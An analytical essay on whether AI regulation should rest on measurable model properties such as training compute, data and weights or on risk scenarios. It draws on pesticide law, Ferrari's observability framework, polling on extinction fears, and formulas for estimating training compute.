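# Whether AI regulation should target measurable model properties or speculative risk scenarios

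## What a rule about a generative model can be attached to

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of data to produce new text, images, sound, video or code. OpenAI brought such models to the general public when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and governments have been writing rules for them since. Governments and the scholars who advise them disagree about what those rules should apply to. Some want to regulate features of the model that an outsider can observe, inspect or change, such as the amount of computation used to build it, the data it learned from, or its score on a test. Others would start from risk scenarios, which describe how a model could lead to serious harm through a chain of events, such as a novice using one to make a pathogen. Still others would regulate what people do with the model, or the companies that build it, rather than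 the model itself.

Two inspectors who measure the same property of a model should get the same number, but that number may have little to do with harm. A rule based on a risk scenario addresses the harm directly, but often nobody can say how likely that harm is. Much of the argument is about which weakness causes more problems in practice.

### How developers make a model

To build a language model, a developer first collects text from websites, books and computer code, far more than any person could read. The developer also picks an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that turns an input into an output. Most language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. The calculations use billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. These start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish.

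Pre-training sets a model's weights. The training program hides a word in a passage, has the model guess it, compares the guess with the real word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. In many models, the hidden word is always the next one. Engineers call the method self-supervision because nobody has to label the data; the text already contains the hidden words. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat self-supervision as perhaps the most distinctive feature of these systems. In learning to predict the hidden words, a model builds an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it to do. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations its training takes, measured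 in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the finished model's weights further, using a smaller set of chosen examples or rewarding the answers that people prefer. Wang and colleagues point out that another company can also fine-tune the model without knowing how its maker built it, and that the maker need not know what the company wants it for.

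The developer then releases the model, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access or by publishing them for anyone to download. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies. The law firm Stibbe, in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Generative AI* (2023), describes ChatGPT as an application and GPT as the foundation model underneath. A foundation model, also called a general-purpose model, can do many tasks, and others can build products on it. The same model may screen job applicants, which risks discrimination; draft legal documents, which risks invented facts and leaks of client information; and write children's stories, which risks unsuitable material. Older, task-specific AI was easier for lawmakers to picture. For example, a program that only scores loan applicants learns from past applicants whose outcomes the bank already knows.

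### Triggers and duties

A rule about generative models has a trigger, which is the condition that brings a model or a company under the rule, and a duty, which is what the rule then requires. Suppose a law requires every lorry above a certain weight to carry a device that records the driver's hours. The trigger is the lorry's weight, and the duty is to carry the recorder. The lawmaker is worried about tired drivers, but neither the trigger nor the duty refers to tiredness.

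A rule's trigger and its duty can each be based on a property of the model, a risk, a use or a company. A rule is property-based if its trigger or duty depends on a feature of the model itself, and risk-based if either depends on an assessment of how likely and how severe a harm would be. A law can be both, for example by requiring the makers of all models above some level of training compute to assess the chance of a catastrophe.

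Some bills define AI in a way that doesn't match their requirements. Wang and colleagues found that a New York bill, A6453-B, defines AI as a system able to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which covers the loan-scoring program, although its provisions on the theft of model weights are clearly meant for generative systems. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, has the opposite problem. Its definition covers systems that generate content, but it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank can list the factors in a credit score, but no such list exists for a paragraph written by a general-purpose model.

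### Hazard and risk: the pesticide quarrel

Chemicals lawyers have been through a similar dispute, and their vocabulary is useful. A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whatever the chance that it will. Risk brings in the chance. Leonelli (2022), in *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks*, gives the technical definition: risk is a function of the probability of an adverse effect and the severity of that effect, following exposure to a hazard. The usual shorthand is a product:

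risk = probability × severity

Bleach is the same hazard on a high shelf as on a nursery floor, but the risk is very different. The formula also gives unlike risks the same value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 both come to $10,000. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, follows the legal scholar Julia Black in objecting that the formula uses one scale for harms that people cannot readily compare, such as poverty and the loss of species.

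European pesticide law excludes some substances because of their intrinsic properties. *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), as adopted, requires regulators to refuse any active substance in the top two categories of mutagen (a substance that damages genes), however little of it would reach anyone. They must also refuse carcinogens, substances toxic to reproduction and those that disrupt hormones, unless human exposure is negligible, for instance because farmers use the product only in closed systems and residues on food stay below a set limit. The rule most like a compute threshold covers very persistent, very bioaccumulative substances. Regulators must refuse a chemical if its half-life in water exceeds 60 days and it builds up in aquatic species to more than 5,000 times the concentration in the surrounding water, even if nobody has shown that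 it is toxic.

Leonelli describes a broader test in American law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency registers a pesticide if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects". The statute defines "unreasonable" by reference to economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. She cites figures of 692 permitted active ingredients in the United States and 468 in the EU, though differences in crops and markets presumably explain some of the gap. Paulini (2020), in *Fact or Fiction?*, explains that a harmful property rules a substance out under a hazard-based approach, while under a risk-based approach regulators may still authorise it if the harm is low, manageable or worth accepting for the benefits. She adds that even the EU can temporarily approve a substance that fails its criteria when nothing else will control a serious danger to plants.

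The campaign group ChemSec argues in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) that the hazard approach spares regulators elaborate probability calculations and suits chemicals whose exposure levels are hard to assess or control. Critics call the approach irrational and inefficient because it can block a substance that careful users would handle without harm.

Leonelli thinks the whole contrast is a myth. She reads the European cut-offs as a rebuttable presumption that no level of exposure is safe, and so as a judgement about risk that lawmakers have made in advance for a whole class of substances. This fits the rule on carcinogens better than the rule on mutagens, which has no exception for low exposure. A compute threshold can also be a risk judgement made in advance, so it matters what evidence supported it. Regulators can test whether a substance causes cancer, but a count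 of arithmetic operations has no such direct link to any harm, and whoever defends the threshold has to establish one.

The EU is still debating how long a finding should remain valid. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to streamline the renewal of pesticide approvals, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the simplification and strengthening of food* (2025). Parliament has postponed its vote on open-ended approvals until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026). That report came a day after 52 learned societies and medical organisations published a warning about the health risks. Developers change their AI models every few months, while a pesticide remains the same molecule between reviews.

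### When nobody can give the probability

The formula for risk requires a probability, which isn't always available. An insurer with records of a million drivers can estimate the chance of a crash, but no comparable records exist for a kind of model that came out last month. Scholars of regulation therefore distinguish risk, where the probability can be quantified, from uncertainty, where it can't. Fry, again following Black, divides uncertainty into outcomes that people can foresee but can't assign a probability to, and outcomes that nobody has thought of.

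Fry places some AI harms in that last group, and on this ground attacks the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into tiers from "unacceptable" to "minimal" risk. Fry complains that the legislators never explained how they calculated any probability. This complaint seems a little harsh, because people can rank dangers sensibly without calculating their probabilities. Still, a system is placed in the "high risk" tier mostly because of its use, such as in hiring or border control, so a law can be called risk-based even when a use triggers its rules.

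Leonelli separates doubt about the hazard (whether a property causes harm at all) from doubt about the path by which harm would come about. With a language model and a pathogen, one can doubt that the model can provide any dangerous information, or accept that it can but doubt that a novice would complete the remaining laboratory work.

Legal systems differ on what to do in the meantime. Under the EU's precautionary principle, which Paulini traces through the case law, authorities may take protective measures before anyone has established how real or serious a danger is, and some judgments require them to. The American tradition, as Leonelli describes it, tends to require proof. When science has not established how the harm would occur, regulators tend to treat the doubt as theoretical and give it little weight. So a European agency might act on a scenario that an American one would dismiss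 as speculative on the same evidence.

### One model, four rules

Suppose a company, Northmoor, has made a language model, Kestrel. (The thresholds below are also invented.) Training Kestrel took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Northmoor spends $2 billion a year on AI and sells access to Kestrel over the internet. One customer, a hospital, uses the model to rank emergency patients by urgency.

| Target | The rule | What an inspector would check |
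|---|---|---|
| Property | Whoever trains a model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations must publish a summary of its training data. | Records of how many chips ran and for how long; then the summary against the data itself. |
| Risk | Nobody may release a model that makes a mass-casualty biological attack appreciably more likely. | Northmoor's assessment: the steps from a question to an attack, the evidence for each, and the probability at the end. |
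| Use | A hospital that ranks emergency patients with a model must have a clinician confirm each ranking. | Patient records at the hospital. The inspector need never see Kestrel. |
| Company | A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI must protect staff who report dangers to the regulator. | Northmoor's accounts, its employment contracts, and what happened to people who complained. |

Small changes to the story show that these rules cover different cases. If a rival builds a model that matches Kestrel's abilities with a tenth of the computation, the property rule doesn't cover it. If the rival is also a small firm, the company rule doesn't cover it either. The rule on hospital use doesn't apply to a lone user who asks Kestrel about pathogens. The risk rule, as written, covers all of these cases, but two careful inspectors can read the same assessment, which Northmoor itself wrote,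 and disagree about what "appreciably" means.

A legislator can also combine rows, using the compute trigger to determine which developers are covered and requiring them to carry out the biological assessment. This exempts small developers and makes clear who must do an assessment, but it still misses a rival model trained efficiently enough to stay below the trigger.

### How the dispute took shape in 2023

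The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated only applications of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The draft had no obvious place for a model that could be used for almost any application.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. But the European Parliament was already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory. Late in 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to extend some duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, and left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. Corporate Europe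 Observatory blames intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted their customers to bear the burden of compliance.

After ChatGPT made the question of regulation urgent, Italy temporarily banned it in early 2023 over data privacy, one of several early moves listed in AlgoSoc's *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement did not mention any feature of a model or propose a law.

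Fifteen days later the European Parliament approved its own version of the AI Act. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* that it would have major effects on systems like ChatGPT. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), this version added the term "foundation model" to the legal text and put duties on such models whatever their risk category. The extinction statement can hardly have been the cause, since two committees had backed the text earlier in May. China's interim measures took effect in August and included security assessments, disclosure of training data and mandatory watermarks on AI-generated content.

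An introduction by Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch, which AlgoSoc republished that December, gave the preference for measurable properties a theoretical basis. It proposed that oversight of generative AI needs three conditions: industrial observability, public inspectability and technical modifiability. It argued that people should see these systems as "negotiable objects" rather than "mysterious forces that pose existential risks for humanity". EU negotiators reached their deal the same month. According to Tech Policy Press, the deal set baseline duties for every general-purpose model, with a lighter version for open-source models, and stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have once its training compute passes a set threshold.

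## The case for governing models by their observable, inspectable and modifiable properties

The Utrecht researchers Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch proposed the three conditions of observability, inspectability and modifiability in the 2023 article whose introduction AlgoSoc republished. They start from the fact that the companies that own the most advanced models keep most of the parts secret, so a government has to find out what a model is before it can regulate it. Ferrari (2025), in *The Governance of Generative AI*, extends the argument and draws a much blunter conclusion. He finished that chapter in December 2023, before the AI Act became law, and parts of it are out of date.

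### Deciding what the thing is

Ferrari borrows the idea of a regulatory object from the legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher. A regulatory object is whatever regulators understand to be the "thing" they are regulating. Regulators can understand the same thing in different ways, as Fisher shows with industrial chemicals in an article whose abstract appears in Discard Studies' *Special Issue on International Chemicals Regulation Following the Minamata Convention* (2014). She finds that the main American statute treats chemicals as risky objects, the EU's REACH regime as market objects, and a Californian programme as scientific objects.

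Creating such an object can take a lot of work, as it did for genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s the EU set out to trace every modified organism that passed through its territory. *Creating a new object of government* (Lezaun, 2006) describes how officials had to decide what to trace, since maize plants breed and their grain becomes flour and then biscuits. They settled on the "transformation event", the act of genetic modification from which all the later plants descend. International rules gave each event an unambiguous name, and laboratories developed tests to detect its DNA fragments. Traders had to record modified material and pass the information on with every sale, so inspectors could check the paperwork against the DNA.

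The training run might be a language model's equivalent of the transformation event. But other companies fine-tune the finished model, so lawmakers have to decide whether the result is a new model or the same one. They also need a test to identify the regulated model.

Ferrari's other precedent, Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, is closer to software. It covers programs that buy and sell shares within microseconds, and the financial regulator BaFin began to apply it in 2013. As The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany's Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016) explains, a firm must label each trading decision with a number that identifies the algorithm behind it. The regulator can then trace trades to algorithms while the firm keeps its code secret.

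The article reports the findings of Nathan Coombs, a researcher at Edinburgh, who views the rule fairly favorably despite its gaps. Firms must report "material changes" to an algorithm, but they may change one every few weeks and have to decide for themselves what counts as "material". Investigators can't detect market manipulation from the numbers alone, but the numbers give them somewhere to start. Coombs also found that the rule unintentionally gave compliance officers, whom traders used to brush aside, a reason to learn how the strategies worked.

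Seyfert, a sociologist who studied the same law, argues that such rules help determine what an algorithm is. Ferrari takes from him the point that regulators had to separate the algorithm from the trading platform and the firm before they could call any algorithm manipulative.

These precedents support Ferrari's demand for a precise object, but they give less support to the idea that properties can replace risk as the basis for rules. American law treats chemicals as risky from the outset, and the German act's stated aim is to "mitigate the potential risks" of fast and complex trading. German lawmakers had a danger in mind first and then looked for something they could measure.

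### Three conditions, each a matter of degree

The word "observability" comes from *Towards platform observability* (Rieder and Hofmann, 2020), a paper about online platforms such as YouTube and Airbnb. Rieder and Hofmann think the usual demand for transparency rests on a bad metaphor, that of a black box someone could open. They use "observability" for the conditions under which outsiders can keep watching a platform, whereas transparency nominally describes a state that exists or doesn't. YouTube, for example, uses one learned model to pick several hundred candidate videos and another to rank them, and both draw on what users do. An audit captures such a system at a single moment, and the system will have changed by the time the auditors publish.

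Rieder and Hofmann therefore want continuous access. In one of their examples, German filling stations must report their prices in real time to a unit of the cartel office, which makes them available to apps. In another, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin before the 2017 German election that recorded what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates. Rieder and Hofmann also complain that platforms refuse to release data and then cite the lack of independent studies as evidence that they do no harm.

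Ferrari and his colleagues apply this to the whole generative AI industry. Ferrari describes the industry as a tree, with applications such as chatbots at the top, models as the trunk, and chips and data centres beneath. An observer might learn that a start-up's legal assistant runs on GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's data centres. Observability is a matter of degree because outsiders may know who supplies the chips but not which products depend on a given model, and information available this year may be unavailable the next.

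Inspectability concerns the model itself. Instead of classing models as either open or closed, Ferrari uses a scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman. At one end, nobody outside the company can access the system. In between, the developer may release it in stages, let people use it on the developer's own servers, or let them download it. At the other end, everything is public. Ferrari allows that a closed model with robust safety controls may be preferable to an open one without them. Stanford researchers released an open model called Alpaca and then took it offline over safety concerns.

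Modifiability is the capacity to make fundamental changes to a model so that it serves public values. It also comes in degrees, since a government might be able to require a label on the output but not different training data. Ferrari acknowledges that a bad government can use the same power. China forbids people to remove the marks that identify AI-generated content, and he regards watermarking there as a form of censorship. Chinese regulators define the systems they may alter as broadly as possible, which lets them choose their targets later.

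According to the introduction on AlgoSoc, each condition depends on the others. Suppose a hospital's chatbot repeats details from patients' records. Fixing this means removing the records from the data and retraining that part of the system, which requires modifiability. Finding the records requires inspecting the right dataset, and requesting that dataset requires knowing whether the hospital, the start-up that sold it the chatbot or the maker of the underlying model did the fine-tuning. With observability alone, a regulator could identify who was responsible but could not fix the leak.

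### Five layers of a model

Ferrari divides a model into five layers to make inspection and modification concrete. For each layer, he lists what form the information takes, who could change it, and why they might want to. An outsider can learn about any layer by examining it directly or by reading the model card, in which the developer describes the model. Model cards are a poor substitute for direct examination, and researchers and two American senators have criticised those of OpenAI and Meta for leaving out too much.

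*Pre-training data.* An inspector would examine the text, images or video that the model learned from. OpenAI has named some of its sources, such as Wikipedia, and withheld others. Meta gave pointers to the data behind its LLaMA models but often left out how it had selected and processed that data. Only the developer can change this data, and it has to do so before or during pre-training or else retrain the model on the altered data. Ferrari's reasons for changing it are to reduce bias and harmful content in the output and to enforce data protection law. Developers can, for instance, mask gendered pronouns and first names in the text.

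*Fine-tuning data* often consist of dialogues or of labels that mark good and bad answers. Google disclosed which databases it used for Med-PaLM, its medical version of PaLM, including more than 200,000 question-and-answer sets. Most commercial developers cite competition and disclose nothing. Companies that deploy a model can change these data, so this layer gives people outside the original developer the most room to act. Where a model permits further fine-tuning, Ferrari wants both users and regulators to be able to change the specialist data completely. Where the data belong to the developer and are built into the released model, he wants outsiders to see them, so that they can tell which toxic or badly formed answers the developer has filtered out.

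A model's architecture, the plan of its calculations, fits in a configuration file, which the makers of open models such as BLOOM publish and the makers of closed models don't. A developer can change the architecture to make a model smaller, quicker to train or more energy-efficient, but this makes sense only before pre-training, because changing it afterwards tends to break the model.

A model's weights are stored in their own file, which open developers usually publish and commercial developers usually keep private. Ferrari writes that there is "No reason to modify" them, explaining that they are the end result of training and that altering them by hand would probably just make the model worse.

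The last layer is the *scripts*, the code that runs the training and produces the output. Open projects share much of this code, and many users contribute to it. A closed developer may offer only the code that connects a customer to its servers. Access to the scripts gives people control over copying the model, retraining it from scratch and generating output.

The list is useful because the layers need different kinds of inspection. A person can read a configuration file, but a dataset of this size needs software and a sampling plan. Ferrari complains that the near-final AI Act demanded transparency without distinguishing between the layers. According to Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI*, he and his two colleagues had similarly told the Dutch government that lawmakers had not specified which technical details companies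 must open up, or to whom. The call for specificity seems to me the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company can meet a vague transparency requirement without disclosing anything specific.

### The step from properties to extinction

Ferrari ends his chapter by arguing that lawmakers must ground oversight in material properties, "not in speculative ideas about human extinction". He doesn't set out the argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

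1. Regulators can oversee a system only once they have identified it as a distinct object.
2. What identifies a generative AI system is its material properties, meaning its data, files and code and its place in the industry.
3. Outsiders can observe, inspect and change these properties to some degree, so a democracy can negotiate over them.
4. People who see AI as a carrier of existential risk stop seeing it as something they can negotiate over.
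5. Companies often use talk of superintelligence to influence the people who write the rules.
6. Therefore oversight should rest on material properties and not on ideas about extinction.

The first three premises are plausible, but they support only half of the conclusion, that oversight should rest on a model's properties. Inspectors can't examine a scenario, so a law has to name something they can examine. But a person who fears that a model will help someone make a pathogen can accept all of this, since she too wants to know what biology texts were in the training data and who holds the weights. Ferrari needs the claims about negotiation and companies to support the other half, that oversight should not rest on extinction.

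His claim about negotiation is unclear. He writes that if people perceive AI systems as carriers of existential risk, "their right to exist precludes democratic negotiation". He probably means that people who see AI as an overwhelming force, like an asteroid, will wait for it to arrive or leave it to experts rather than vote on it. Yet governments have negotiated for decades over nuclear weapons, which also carry existential risk. Fear of annihilation led Washington and Moscow to negotiate, and measurable properties gave them something to agree on. Their treaties counted missiles and warheads and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

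Ferrari could fall back on a more modest claim, that lawmakers may worry about anything but their rules must require something an official can check. A rule that only describes a frightening scenario gives power to whoever interprets it. AI companies are often the interpreters, because they have the models and much of the expertise. I find this version persuasive, but it is advice on how to draft a rule and still allows extinction risk as a reason for having one.

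### Problems inside the framework

Ferrari's case is about companies as well as models. The 2023 article speaks of "industrial observability", and its subject is who owns what and who depends on whom. Ferrari's separate policy essay, *The age of digital democracy*, goes further and argues that the main problem is the dominance of a handful of large technology companies. It proposes turning AI infrastructure into a public utility, like water or electricity. A legislator could measure every property of every model without reducing that dominance. The reply would be that this is why the 2023 article insists that models be observable, inspectable and modifiable together. A small European firm that builds on GPT-4 can't open up a model it only rents, so a rule about the model has to take account of the market or it will burden the wrong company. That is a fair reply, but it makes the proposal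 a hybrid that regulates both models and companies.

A more serious gap is that Ferrari's framework contains no limits like the 60-day half-life in European pesticide law. An inspector who has seen all five layers still doesn't know how much bias is too much or when to forbid a release. Nor is any of the layers a record of how the model behaves in tests. Ferrari describes the conditions as benchmarks for judging how democratic an oversight system is, and he would presumably say that elected bodies should set the limits once they can inspect the models. But to choose a limit, they will need some account of what goes wrong when a model exceeds it.

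He supplies several such accounts himself. His reasons for changing a model include biased output, misinformation, breaches of privacy, copyright infringement and energy use, and most of these are harms. A regulator who orders a developer to clean its training data expects this to prevent harm. His approach therefore also regulates for risk, but he objects to one family of risks. His best defence is that people have documented the harms on his list and can often measure them, while nobody has observed AI cause an extinction. The dispute is then about how much evidence of a harm is needed to justify a rule, rather than about properties versus risks.

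The entry for weights is now the most outdated. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so even in 2023, altering a model through the second layer also altered the fourth. Ferrari probably meant that nobody should edit the numbers by hand, which was sensible advice when hardly anyone could say what a particular number did. Researchers have since developed more deliberate ways of changing weights. The omission matters for policy because it leaves regulators few options for a finished model found to have a dangerous skill, beyond having it fine-tuned, filtering its output or ordering the developer to start again.

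Rieder and Hofmann also point out that even a simple spam filter bases its decision on every word in a message, so nobody can trace the result to a few factors. An inspector with full access to a large model's weights would have billions of numbers and little idea of what they do together. Rieder and Hofmann see this as a reason to observe what a system does in use over a long period.

### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

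Ferrari cites a single 2023 article, by the journalist Billy Perrigo, for his claim that companies use talk of superintelligence to sway lawmakers. His most concrete example of corporate pressure is unrelated to extinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. The threat had some weight because so many Europeans and large companies used ChatGPT.

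*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of other critics who have argued the point at greater length. In its reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, allowing companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that don't yet exist. The paper is not a neutral source, because Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. Its objections to the critics' reasoning still deserve to be considered individually.

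Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of doom, and that seems right. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in the debates about their industries too, and they played the dangers down. Swoboda and colleagues concede that pressure for self-regulation can distract from current harms, though they attribute it to ordinary commercial behaviour. They also think warning of extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because a frightened public is likely to want more of it.

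AI companies have different interests in whether regulation targets extinction risk. Meta's leaders, unlike those of its main rivals, did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, was among those who dismissed such fears as speculative and futuristic. Meta was giving away the weights of its models at the time, and rules based on extinction scenarios would probably have threatened that practice more than any other. Any argument for distrusting a company's warnings because of its profit motive therefore applies to its reassurances too.

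The industry's political money has mostly gone toward keeping regulation light. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen were among those who put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 American midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light-touch regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). This fits poorly with the theory that the industry seeks protection behind talk of catastrophe. Ferrari could reply that a company's chief executive can warn about a distant catastrophe while its president pays to defeat rules that would apply next year. The 2023 statement proposed no law, so signing it committed nobody to anything. That reply explains why the warnings might have carried little risk for the companies, but it doesn't show that the warnings won them any leniency.

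### Does it crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction on 10,800 members of the public in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five headlines, with short opening texts, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

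The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Instead, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. They rose by 0.12 points in the third, but that increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing, which was needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and some would look true by chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

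One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected P value was 0.051, too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that basis alone. The third experiment is a better reason to discount it. That experiment had more participants, each of whom was asked about every type of outcome, and the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

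The experiments show that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the few minutes a survey takes. Years of coverage might have a different effect. Survey respondents can also rate every risk as worrying, but Ferrari's complaint is about parliaments and regulators, which have limited time and staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

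Polls provide some evidence about the longer run, though they can't isolate the effect of extinction talk. Worry about jobs has grown over the same years in which warnings of extinction became common. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew figures in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival. They were even more worried about people using AI to harm others. The exact percentages call for some caution, because Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that the wording and the choice of answers shifted the results considerably, although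 negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

The Quinnipiac figures also suggest that people who fear AI still think there is something to negotiate. In that poll, 73% of respondents were worried about human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If the pollsters asked everyone both questions, at least 59% must have held both views. Another September survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it.

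A different poll gives Ferrari some support. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in thirteen of those who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue, barely more than the 6% among all voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, also argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. This looks a little like the resignation Ferrari fears. But the 6% covers every worry about AI, including jobs, so voters aren't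 giving the nearer harms much priority either.

There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting will naturally take up global dangers, and they point to domestic policy. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples count against the claim that politicians had abandoned present harms, but they can't show what the same officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. To test that, researchers would have to compare how legislatures and agencies divided their time and budgets before and after the warnings spread.

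## Measuring how a model was built: compute, data, architecture and weights

Lawmakers use training compute as a trigger for regulation more often than any other property of a model, though it isn't one of Ferrari's five layers. Its appeal is mostly practical. A company must book its chips well before it trains a large model, so it can estimate the compute in advance, and outsiders can check part of that estimate without seeing the model. The data, architecture and weights reveal more about what the developer built, but they are harder to reduce to a single number, and developers guard them more closely.

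### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the six comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to shift each weight, takes about four more.

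Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, so the smaller model falls below the threshold and the larger one above it. The formula's factor of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate carbon emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8. Any value in that range would leave both models' classifications unchanged. But a model with 110 billion parameters trained on the same data would fall below the threshold with a factor of six (9.9 × 10²⁴) and above it with a factor of eight (1.3 × 10²⁵).

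The larger example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ for it from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts, a difference of about 6%. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, an inspector should count only the active parameters. If 40 billion of 400 billion parameters are active, this reduces the estimate by a factor of ten.

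The alternative is to start from the machines:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, partly because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 64 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

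This method also works for models that the first formula doesn't fit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply it to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines let developers use either method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions.

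The developer has to supply most of the inputs for both methods. Developers usually guard the size of a model and its dataset more closely than the number of chips, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. Even when researchers have had to guess some of the inputs, the two methods have usually agreed to within a factor of two.

A developer can understate the compute used in a training run in several ways. Reporting 20% utilisation for a run that achieved 40% halves the total. Quoting a chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic when the run used 8-bit numbers also cuts the total by about half, because the chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. A developer can also report training as other work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a company that reports using 80% of its data centre to serve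 customers when it is using all of it to train one model.

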